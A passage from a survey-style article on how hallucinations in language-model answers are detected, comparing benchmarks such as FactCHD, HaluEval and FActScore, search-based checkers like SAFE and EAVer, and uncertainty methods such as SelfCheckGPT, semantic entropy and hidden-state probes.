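| Set operation | 68.18 | 87.90 | 9.52 |
| All | 70.66 | 83.56 | 30.48 |

Gold evidence, the facts from which each item was made, raised the overall score by 13 points. When the model instead got the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched by keyword, the score rose by less than one point, to 71.32. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the quality of the paragraphs and to Wikipedia covering only some of the dataset's subjects. The larger gain from gold evidence supports this explanation, but gold evidence is unusually easy to use because it has no irrelevant text to sort through, so the 13-point gain is the most that retrieval could add.

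The gain also varied greatly by pattern. Scores on multi-hop questions rose by 33 points, probably because the hard part is finding the linked facts, and the evidence lists them. Scores on comparisons barely changed, and better evidence won't help a model that can't compare the values it is given. Gold evidence gives the model both heights, so it only needs to see that 189 is more than 183, yet its score stays close to what it would get by flagging everything, assuming that the comparisons are balanced too.

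The overall score dropped by 40 points without the question, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the question is essential. It clearly is for some answers, since nobody can tell whether "*Top Gun* and *Jerry Maguire*" is wrong without knowing which films the user wanted. But "Chris Paul is taller than Franklin D. Roosevelt" is a complete claim, which a detector can check without the question. If missing information were the whole cause of the drop, scores should have fallen much less for comparisons like this one than for set operations, but both fell to between 9 and 10.

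A change in how often the model flags answers would explain this better. A detector that flags 22% of answers at random would get the overall score of 30.48, and one that flags about 5% at random would get the scores on the three harder patterns. If the model had lost all useful information but flagged every answer, it would have scored 67, only four points below its original score. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much the question helped the model. Separate figures for precision and recall would help, as would AUROC, which doesn't depend on the model's threshold for flagging an answer.

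Chen and colleagues also left the question out during fine-tuning, which produced a different model, and that training may be why it flags answers less often. A more direct test would first rewrite half of the answers as complete statements, then give a single detector every answer both with and without its question.

### Truth-Triangulator

In the main results, where no detector had gold evidence, a system of three models had the best verdict score. The "Truth Seeker", GPT-3.5 with a search engine, searches for outside evidence. The "Truth Guardian", the tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, relies on its training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT as the "Fact Verdict Manager", to choose between the two verdicts based on the reasons given for each.

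The paper shows how this works on a real ChatGPT error from outside the dataset. Asked who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was, ChatGPT answered Queen Urraca of Castile, who was his wife. The Guardian returned FACTUAL on the grounds that the evidence showed Urraca to be his mother, which only repeats the answer. The Seeker found a biographical entry that gives Afonso's parents as Sancho I and Dulcia of Barcelona, and returned NON-FACTUAL. The Manager chose the Seeker's verdict because a source supported it.

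Trusting the search alone would have been enough in this case, but not on the whole test, where the Seeker alone scored 68.63 and the Guardian alone 74.73. Combining them raised the score to 78.15. The gain was largest on multi-hop questions, where the combined system scored 5 points above the better of the two. On comparisons it scored 66.27, still no better than flagging everything and lower than the tuned Alpaca-7B on its own.

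How much of the gain comes from cross-checking is unclear. The Manager was fine-tuned separately, so it may also have learned patterns in the dataset, such as how often to flag an inconsistency. It would be useful to compare it with a Manager that has the same training but sees only one of the two opinions.

The two models can also agree when their reasons are unsound. In a second example, both correctly accepted that the psychotherapist Shelley Wright was the first wife of the television host Jeff Probst, but the Guardian added that Wright was a television producer, apparently confusing her with Probst.

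### HaluEval and newer datasets

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had already used ChatGPT to produce wrong answers for *HaluEval*, but without written explanations. The dataset has 30,000 artificial examples, a third of them for question answering, and 5,000 real ChatGPT responses that people labelled.

The question-answering part of HaluEval uses 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies a correct answer and a relevant passage for each question. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one with each of two prompting methods, and then chose the more plausible one. One question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The correct answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party". In the test, a detector is given either the correct or the false answer. Since the correct answers come from HotpotQA and the false ones from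 ChatGPT, a detector might do well by recognising ChatGPT's style.

ChatGPT itself judged 62.59% of these answers correctly. Giving it facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised its accuracy to 76.83%, while asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 59.58%. *HuDEx* reports much higher accuracy for newer models, with 86.6% for GPT-4o and 82.7% for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B reached only 59.4% on FactCHD, and part of the gap between its two scores may come from the background passages, which FactCHD doesn't have.

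Researchers still use HaluEval but sometimes misdescribe it. The false answers in its 10,000 question–answer pairs come from ChatGPT, which was instructed to write false answers. The pairs have no human annotation, as the thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) notes. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) wrongly describes the pairs as human-annotated and their labels as coming from real model outputs.

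The human labels are in the other part, for which three people judged each of the 5,000 real responses and marked passages that were false, unverifiable or irrelevant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.811. They found hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5%. This is not ChatGPT's error rate on ordinary requests, because Li and colleagues chose the requests on which three sampled responses differed most.

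A detector that never flags anything would be right on 80.46% of these responses. None of the eleven models in the main comparison did better, and the best reached 80.42%. ChatGPT scored 79.44% in that comparison but 86.22% in a second experiment, which would beat the baseline. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 20.46%, close to the 19.54% it would get by flagging everything, yet on FactCHD it flagged almost nothing. Its scores therefore probably depend more on the prompt than on its knowledge.

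Some newer datasets give more detail about each error. ReFact, used in the 2025 thesis, has 1,001 questions from the Reddit forum AskScience, each with a genuine answer and a version of that answer containing a false detail. People checked the items, and the dataset records where each change is, but not why it is wrong. *HalluScore* (2026) has 827 Arabic question–answer pairs with explanations that people reviewed for accuracy and clarity.

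*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic dataset that is the closest successor to FactCHD. Experts wrote 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. A single Arabic-centred model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, answered them and was not told to make mistakes. In the 1,789 answers that contained errors, the experts marked the exact characters of 2,419 separate errors and explained each one.

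For example, one question is which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model's answer was Surat al-Hajj, verses 18 and 29. Only "29" is marked as an error, with the explanation that the chapter is right but the second verse should be 77. A FactCHD chain, by contrast, applies to the whole answer. The finer marking matters because 22% of the faulty Arabic answers contain more than one error, and a detector could find one while missing the others.

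Two reviewers checked the experts' work, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error. They reviewed records the experts had already filled in, so agreement may be higher than between people labelling from scratch. Even with these natural errors, faulty answers tended to be longer. They averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for sound answers, and 20% of answers with five words or fewer were faulty, compared with 56% of those with more than 60.

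Unlike FactCHD, the dataset has no explanations for correct answers, so it can't be used to test whether a detector accepts an answer for good reasons. Its first public competition, *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), didn't use the explanations the dataset does have. It scored entrants only on labelling each answer and picking the correct one from six candidates.

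## How is an answer checked against outside evidence?

FactCHD's tuned detector did much better when it was given the facts behind each item. Outside a test, a detector has to find its own evidence, and each statement in a long answer may need a different source. Detectors usually split the answer into claims and check them one at a time.

### From an answer to an explanation

Suppose a user asks who first climbed the Matterhorn, and a model replies: "Edward Whymper's party did, in 1865. Four of the seven climbers died on the way down. The mountain stands on the border between Switzerland and France, and it is the most beautiful in the Alps." A typical detector works through this answer as follows:

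1. A language model splits the answer into five claims: who made the climb, when, how many died, where the mountain is, and how beautiful it is.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Edward Whymper's party did" becomes "Edward Whymper's party was the first to climb the Matterhorn", which takes words from the question.
3. It drops claims that no evidence could settle. The remark about beauty is an opinion, so four claims remain.
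4. A program turns each remaining claim into a search query and collects passages from an encyclopedia or the web.
5. An entailment model or an LLM judge compares each claim with its passages.
6. The program combines the verdicts.

| Rewritten claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Whymper's party was the first to climb the Matterhorn. | Whymper's party made the first ascent. | Supported |
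| The first ascent of the Matterhorn was in 1865. | The party reached the summit on 14 July 1865. | Supported |
| Four of the seven climbers on the first ascent of the Matterhorn died on the way down. | Four of the party of seven fell to their deaths during the descent. | Supported |
| The Matterhorn stands on the border between Switzerland and France. | The Matterhorn is on the border between Switzerland and Italy. | Contradicted |
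| The Matterhorn is the most beautiful mountain in the Alps. | None sought | Not checkable |

The explanation comes from the failed claim and the evidence against it: "The answer is wrong because it puts the Matterhorn on Switzerland's border with France instead of its border with Italy." A detector that judged the whole answer at once might reach the same verdict without showing which statement was wrong.

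Researchers combine the verdicts on individual claims in different ways. One measure, factual correctness, counts the whole answer as wrong if any claim is contradicted. Another is the share of claims that are supported, which is 75% if three out of four are. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, take the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, which run from 0 to 1, and accept the answer if the result is above 0.5. If three true claims score 0.95 each and a false one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.17 and the answer fails. But one false claim counts for less in a longer answer. If nineteen true claims score 0.95 each and a false one scores 0.10, the harmonic mean is 0.67 and the answer passes.

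### FActScore and SAFE

Much of this procedure goes back to a study of biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity to write about 183 people, then measured how much of each text Wikipedia supported. They split the texts because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. For a response with a set of claims A and a source C:

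FActScore = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's score is the average over its responses, excluding refusals, so a model can score higher by writing less or by refusing to write about obscure people.

People did the checking first. One group corrected how InstructGPT had split each text into claims, and another marked each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which system had written the text. This was expensive, at $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions that retrieve Wikipedia passages and ask a language model whether each claim is true or false. One version also hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is. It accepts a claim only if it passes both tests.

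| Who or what labelled the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 7B with retrieval | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama 7B with retrieval and the word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Random labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For each system, at least one automatic version came within 2 points of the human score, but no version did so for all three. A total can also be close when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. For example, random labels came closer to the human score for InstructGPT than Llama with retrieval did. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single claims better than Llama with the word test, but its totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further off because most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances.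 FActScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to checking whether one answer is right for a user.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, so it could check answers on many more subjects. For each claim, a language model makes the wording self-contained, decides whether the claim is relevant, writes as many as five search queries and judges the claim from the results. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls to a model or search engine for one claim, or 260 for an answer with 20 claims.

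SAFE has done poorly in later comparisons with human labels. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE with GPT-4o-mini on five groups of human-labeled sentences. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences it accepted and the share of unsupported ones it rejected, was between 53% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) also reports that SAFE agrees with people less than a newer method, BAFE, does. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a replacement, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so they may understate what SAFE could do with a current one.

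### Search agents and their results

Several successors to FActScore changed one step of its procedure. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence. FIRE keeps searching until it has enough evidence to judge a claim. VeriFastScore searches for evidence for each sentence, then extracts and judges all the claims together.

In EAVer, one trained model runs the whole process. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence about each claim. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short memo on what it found, and uses the memo to judge the whole group. In one example, the model sorted five claims into two groups, judged one group without searching, and checked the other with two searches. Zheng and colleagues trained the model on 1,447 worked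 examples by Claude Opus 4.8, which had the correct labels when it wrote the examples.

The methods were compared on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labelled claims from long answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The search counts also include a second dataset.

| Method | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
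| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| EAVer, built on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1, using a fifth as many searches as the next-best method, but it still accepted more than a third of unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 on its own also had a higher macro-F1 than the older search methods, most of which used GPT-4.1. Search mostly made the detector more likely to reject claims. The comparison is rough because each method produced different claims, and a program scored only those whose wording resembled a claim on the human list.

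Skipping the search on high-confidence claims leads to some errors. On a second dataset, EAVer judged 85% of these claims correctly. It did worst on medium-confidence claims, at 67%, even though it searched for evidence on those. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such claims are deceptively familiar. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 brings up pages with both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, when he received it.

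Reports by research agents, which combine findings from many documents, are harder to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFact-Eval, a detector for such reports. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then puts detailed follow-up questions to each document and searches again if there is too little evidence. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, it judged 83.4% of 621 sentences from such reports correctly, compared with 55.9% for SAFE, 52.5% for VeriScore and 58.5% for FIRE. Accepting every sentence would have scored about 60%, higher than all three older methods.

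The labels probably favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts had revised some of them after reading its arguments. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims with independent labels, its verdicts matched about 85% of the labels. It is expensive, at $1.16 per sentence, and a long report can have hundreds of sentences. Checking ten related sentences together reduced the cost to $0.21 but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

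*DeepResearchEval* (2026) uses a similar agent, which labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The agent also checks statements without citations and looks beyond the cited sources, because a cited source can support a false statement.

### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors before the claims are checked. Hu and colleagues examined texts that a detector judged correctly when whole but incorrectly after splitting. Some claims had lost necessary context, become vague or changed meaning, and some texts had been split into redundant fragments.

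One passage says that the success of the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, will depend on factors including its performance in combat. FActScore's splitting prompt produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. VeriScore's prompt omitted that part of the passage. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for and repair such faults, balanced accuracy with FActScore's prompt rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on a set of ChatGPT responses.

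Language models and people often split a sentence into similar claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims, and most of the words matched. ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators in 48 of the other 66.

Filtering out uncheckable claims matters more for some texts than for others. Of the 678 claims in *Factcheck-Bench*, 661 were factual, so skipping the filter would have made little difference. But when Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity's biographies, five were subjective remarks that FActScore counts as errors, such as praise for an actor's achievements.

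### Missing and misleading evidence

A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted only 13 of those 30 unsupported claims. For seven others, annotators had to read a whole page and notice that something was missing, such as a film that an actor's page would have listed if she had appeared in it. A detector given only search snippets can't do this, because a fact missing from a snippet may be elsewhere on the page.

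Snippets can also mislead. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* describes a case in which SAFE ran five searches, got repetitive results, and wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations instead of four. BAFE ran one search, processed the top five results carefully, and reached the right verdict.

On the research reports in *DeepFact*, the older methods often labelled a sentence unsupported when the search found nothing useful, and SAFE rejected 59% of the supported sentences. A detector that treats a failed search as evidence of an error will flag many true statements on specialised subjects.

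More evidence doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues varied how much text ElementCheck received, using GPT-4o-mini. They also tested a second check, in which the detector identifies the undecided parts of a sentence, rewrites them as claims and searches for those.

| Evidence | Second check | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | No | 95% | 16% |
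| 20 snippets | No | 97% | 11% |
| Extracts from full pages | No | 93% | 9% |
| 10 snippets | Yes | 89% | 52% |
| 20 snippets | Yes | 91% | 43% |
| Extracts from full pages | Yes | 90% | 41% |

The detector missed more errors when it was given more text, probably because some of the passages were irrelevant. A second search aimed at the doubtful part worked much better, though the detector then also rejected more true sentences.

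### Sources that contradict each other

Even with perfect retrieval, a detector depends on its source, and FActScore assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the English Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They sampled 700 facts at random and used a search agent, CLAIRE, to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, a rate of 3.3% (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because people checked only the flagged facts and CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

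If contradictions were spread evenly, about half of all answers made up of 20 facts copied from Wikipedia would include at least one fact that Wikipedia contradicts elsewhere. Many of the conflicts are small. In a larger collection assembled by Semnani and colleagues, 55% of the conflicts were numerical, and in 42% of those the numbers, often years, differed by one.

The datasets that researchers use to test detectors also contain conflicting evidence. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported also have evidence against them. For example, one article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title 23 years earlier. A detector that finds the first article will accept the 1515 date, while one that finds the table may reject it.

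Searching for contradictions as well as support would reveal such conflicts, but automatic systems are not very good at this yet. CLAIRE had the best AUROC on Semnani and colleagues' test set, at 75.1%. A detector that finds a conflict must still return a verdict. If ElementCheck can't resolve the conflict, it returns "not enough information", which avoids a false accusation but wrongly suggests that it found nothing relevant. An explanation that quoted both sources would be more useful. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE, which shows the conflicting passages, than with their usual tools.

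### How errors add up

Small error rates on single claims become large ones on long answers. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a true claim with probability a, and one flagged claim is enough to fail the answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that a correct answer with n claims fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and one flagged claim fails the whole answer, then 23% of correct five-claim answers and 64% of correct 20-claim answers will fail. To fail only 5% of correct 20-claim answers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 400. Real detectors wrongly flag far more than that. In its standard form with GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck rejected 13% of supported sentences, and at that rate 94% of correct 20-sentence answers would fail.

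Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. One misleading page can cause wrong verdicts on several related claims, so false alarms tend to fall on the same answers, and fewer answers fail than if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where a detector judges all of an answer's claims correctly or all of them incorrectly, only 5% of correct answers would fail.

False alarms also make explanations less accurate. Suppose an answer has 19 true claims and one false one, and the detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it will flag 0.8 false claims and 0.95 true ones in such an answer. It will usually be right that the answer contains an error, but more than half of the claims it cites as errors will be true.

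A more lenient rule could fail an answer only if the detector flags at least two of its claims. That would cut the share of correct 20-claim answers that fail from 64% to 26%, but the detector would miss many answers with a single mistake, like the one about the Matterhorn.

### Does splitting help?

Researchers disagree about whether splitting sentences into smaller claims makes detectors more accurate. Supporters argue that a claim with one piece of information is easier to search for and judge than a sentence with several. *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of claims involving numbers, reports that splitting these claims into questions improved the verdicts, especially when the evidence conflicted. The improvement came from better retrieval for partly correct claims.

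However, *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for small, specialised models, at two to four times the cost. It recommends against splitting until it shows a clear benefit. FaithLens, a small detector trained to explain its verdicts, also scored about the same with or without splitting.

Hu and colleagues compared three splitting prompts with no splitting. They tested short claims from Wikipedia and longer responses from ChatGPT, with different models as the checker. AlignScore and MiniCheck are entailment models. The figures are balanced accuracy.

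| Text | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weak checker a little on short claims and hurt the strong one. On longer responses, the results depended on the splitting prompt. FActScore's prompt, which produces the most claims, gave the worst results with both checkers.

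Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A be a checker's accuracy on clean input, e the error that retrieval adds when the text is whole, and E the error that splitting and repeated retrieval add together. Splitting helps if:

A(parts) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. With splitting, a weak checker that is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on parts improves from 57% to 68%. A strong checker, with accuracies of 85% and 90%, falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E and e directly, but another of their experiments fits this idea. They joined up to nine single-sentence claims into one text and had a model split it into a set number of parts. For a single claim, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine claims, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

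Evidence matters as well as length. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex Twitter claims about breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part and marked the passages relevant to it. Qwen3-14B then judged the complete claims from different inputs.

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
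| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim works when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. But the gain of 0.06 came from a prompt that already contained the correct verdict on every part, which a working detector wouldn't have. On a smaller test set, where the model relied on its own verdicts, it scored 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection of claims, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

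Strong models probably gain little accuracy from splitting short answers into separate claims, and the finest splitting often makes them less accurate. The better reason to split an answer is to show the user which part is wrong, and splitting only where necessary may give most of that benefit. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) uses the checker's own confidence to decide how finely to split, since confidence closely followed accuracy in its tests.

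ElementCheck uses a sentence's structure to decide how to check it. It maps which people, places and things the sentence connects, judges simple sentences whole, and examines the connections separately only when the map is long or falls into unconnected pieces. On 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, ElementCheck did about as well at separating supported sentences from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 73.8% against 74.4%. It did better when contradicted and undecided sentences also had to be told apart, at 57.1% against 51.8%. Sorting sentences by structure also cut the share that needed a second check from 59% to 21%, with no loss of balanced accuracy.

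## Can errors be found without outside evidence?

Searching for evidence takes time and sometimes finds nothing useful, and GPT-4.1 did fairly well without it in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Some detectors look for signs that the model was uncertain when it produced the answer, instead of checking the facts.

These detectors differ mainly in the information they need. Black-box methods need only text, which every user has. Gray-box methods need the probabilities the model gave its words, and white-box methods need the numbers it computed internally. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold the probabilities and rarely reveal the internal numbers, so white-box methods are mostly limited to open models.

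### Stated confidence and repeated answers

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) test a version of this in *OpenHalDet*, a large comparison of detectors. The prompt shows the model its own answer and asks for a confidence between 0 and 1, and the error score is 1 minus that number. This works if the model tends to give wrong answers lower confidence than correct ones. But the model generates the number as text, as it did the answer, and if it has learned a common misconception, it will probably report high confidence in it.

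Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. A language model usually picks each word or part of a word partly at random, so its answers can vary. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) argue that they vary more when the model lacks the fact. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is likely to be spread over many occupations, so repeated answers will probably disagree.

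Suppose a user asks when climbers first reached the top of the Matterhorn, and the model answers "1865". A detector samples five more answers from the model: "1865", "It was in 1865", "The first ascent was in 1865", "1868" and "1871". Two of the five contradict the original answer, so that answer's error score is about 0.4. If the original answer had been "1871", four would contradict it and the score would be 0.8.

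SelfCheckGPT has five versions. The natural language inference (NLI) version uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each sample is to contradict a sentence, then averages the results. The prompt version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. In a long answer such as a biography, a true but minor detail may be missing from the other samples. The prompt version counts every omission against the detail, while the NLI version weighs only entailment against contradiction.

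Manakul and colleagues tested the idea on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, with 20 samples for each. People labelled the biographies' 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them, a far higher share than a current model would produce when writing about well-known people.

### Perplexity and semantic entropy

A detector that can see the token probabilities may not need extra answers. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found its own wording. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

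Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

The perplexity of three tokens is 1.41 if their probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and 10 if each has a probability of 0.1. On the GPT-3 biographies, a detector using token probabilities scored 83% on the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Guessing would score 73%, the share of items that are wrong.

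Perplexity also rises when a true answer has unusual wording, and because it averages over all tokens, it can hide a single bad one. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a perplexity of 1.05. If one token's probability drops to 0.05, as might happen with an invented year, the perplexity rises only to 1.12.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to separate uncertainty about the facts from variety in the wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure:

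1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability pₖ of a group is its share of the samples, and the entropy is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The five Matterhorn answers form groups of 3, 1 and 1, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all five answers meant 1865, and ln 5, or 1.61, if all five gave different years. Counting groups requires no probabilities from the model, so this version also works on black-box models, as *ShED-HD* (2025) points out.

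Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "1865" doesn't entail "July 1865", so these two go into separate groups although they agree. If one of the three matching answers had included the month, the entropy would have risen from 0.95 to 1.33.

Semantic entropy also measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not the error in a particular answer. In this example, it is 0.95 whether the user saw "1865" or "1871", while SelfCheckGPT's score doubles.

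Other versions weight each sample by its likelihood, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains. This can give badly wrong results for longer answers, because a sequence's likelihood shrinks with every token. Suppose "1871" is the shortest of the five answers and its log-likelihood is 5 higher than each of the others'. It then gets 97% of the weight, and the entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.14, although the model gave three different years. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small changes to the model can shift these probabilities considerably.

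### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. The numbers may carry information about correctness even when the output is wrong.

Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) is a well-known example. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it is a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning the subject matter. They tried it on five layers in each of two 32-layer models.

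A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model, and it may learn features that merely accompany errors in its training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares probes on original and altered versions of statements, and argues that the signal for truth relies on superficial resemblance.

Errors in long answers are also difficult to detect. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) report that SAPLMA had an AUROC of 87% on short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 65% on answers of around 740 tokens from the instruction-tuned version of the model. They counted a long answer as wrong if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked in it were unsupported, so the definition of an error also differs between the two tests.

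Part of the difficulty is that SAPLMA reads the answer at a fixed position, while the error may be anywhere. Fujikawa and Sato instead extracted 256 features from every token and kept each feature's highest value, which raised the AUROC on the long answers to 78%. Because the probe can read each token as the model produces it, the method added a median of only 0.5% to the response time on short answers.

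### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement between a model's answers to the same question is a sign of truth only if its errors vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if the most likely answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing as it did.

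They then built two test sets for each model and dataset, with equal numbers of wrong answers. One had only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that varied. These are the AUROC figures for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 82% | 63% |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 76% | 63% |
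| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 91% | 73% |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 92% | 79% |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a probe on a second model | 94% | 87% |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition, since the researchers chose them by checking that the answers all had the same meaning. The drop for the other detectors is more informative because it suggests that a repeated falsehood also looks more like a fact in the model's probabilities and hidden states.

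How much this matters depends on how many errors are of this kind. If a share s of the errors are self-consistent and the right answers are the same, semantic entropy's overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = s × 46% + (1 − s) × 88%

With s at 30% this gives about 76%, and with s at 60% about 63%. Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. So s grows with model size, and checks based on agreement should work less well as models improve.

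A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The method in the last row of the table therefore feeds the answer to a second model and trains another probe on that model's hidden states. But much of the benefit may come from the second model's size. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model scored 82.5%, a probe on the larger Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 87.4%, and the two together scored 87.9%.

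### OpenHalDet's comparison of 16 detectors

Studies of single detectors tend to use different models, questions and settings. OpenHalDet instead runs 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets, eight for question answering and the others for tasks such as summaries, mathematics and code. The four main models are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with a reference and labelled it correct, a hallucination or an abstention, so its mistakes affect every score. Li and colleagues left out the abstentions. Detectors that compare repeated answers got five samples each.

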